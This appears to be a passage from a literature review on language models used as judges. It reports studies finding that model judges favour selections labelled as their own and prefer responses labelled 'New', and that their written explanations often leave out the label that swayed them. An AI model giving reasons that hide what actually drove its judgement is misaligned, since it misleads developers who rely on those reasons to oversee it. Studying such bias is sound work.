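Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge behaviour, and the models' judgements also change with what they are told about a response. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to score sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. The sets contained no prose, so a model could not recognise its own style.

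When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they did not favour their own. They scored a selection higher when a label said it was their own and lower when the label said it was another model's, whether or not the label was true. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that two model judges chose a response more often when it was labelled "New", and that their written explanations often did not mention the label. Asking such a judge for its reasons is therefore an unreliable way to find out what influenced it.

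These labels concern where a response came from, not what will follow from it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) is closer to the trial with Elfie because it had language models compare routes through a grid. Several small models did badly, mainly because they miscounted how often a route visited the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to do the counting, agreed with the true reward on all 100 pairs. The small models misjudged what had happened on the route, so their mistakes provide no evidence about the effect of a false model of the dynamics.

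No published experiment seems to have told a language-model rater that the ground is safe or slippery and measured the change in its preferences. Such an experiment would be simple to run with the maps that Shaheen and colleagues used. A model can judge the same pair of routes under both announcements without remembering the first, which is impossible with a person. The result would be hard to interpret, because language models are trained to follow instructions, and a change in their answers might reflect obedience to the announcement even more than it did for the students.
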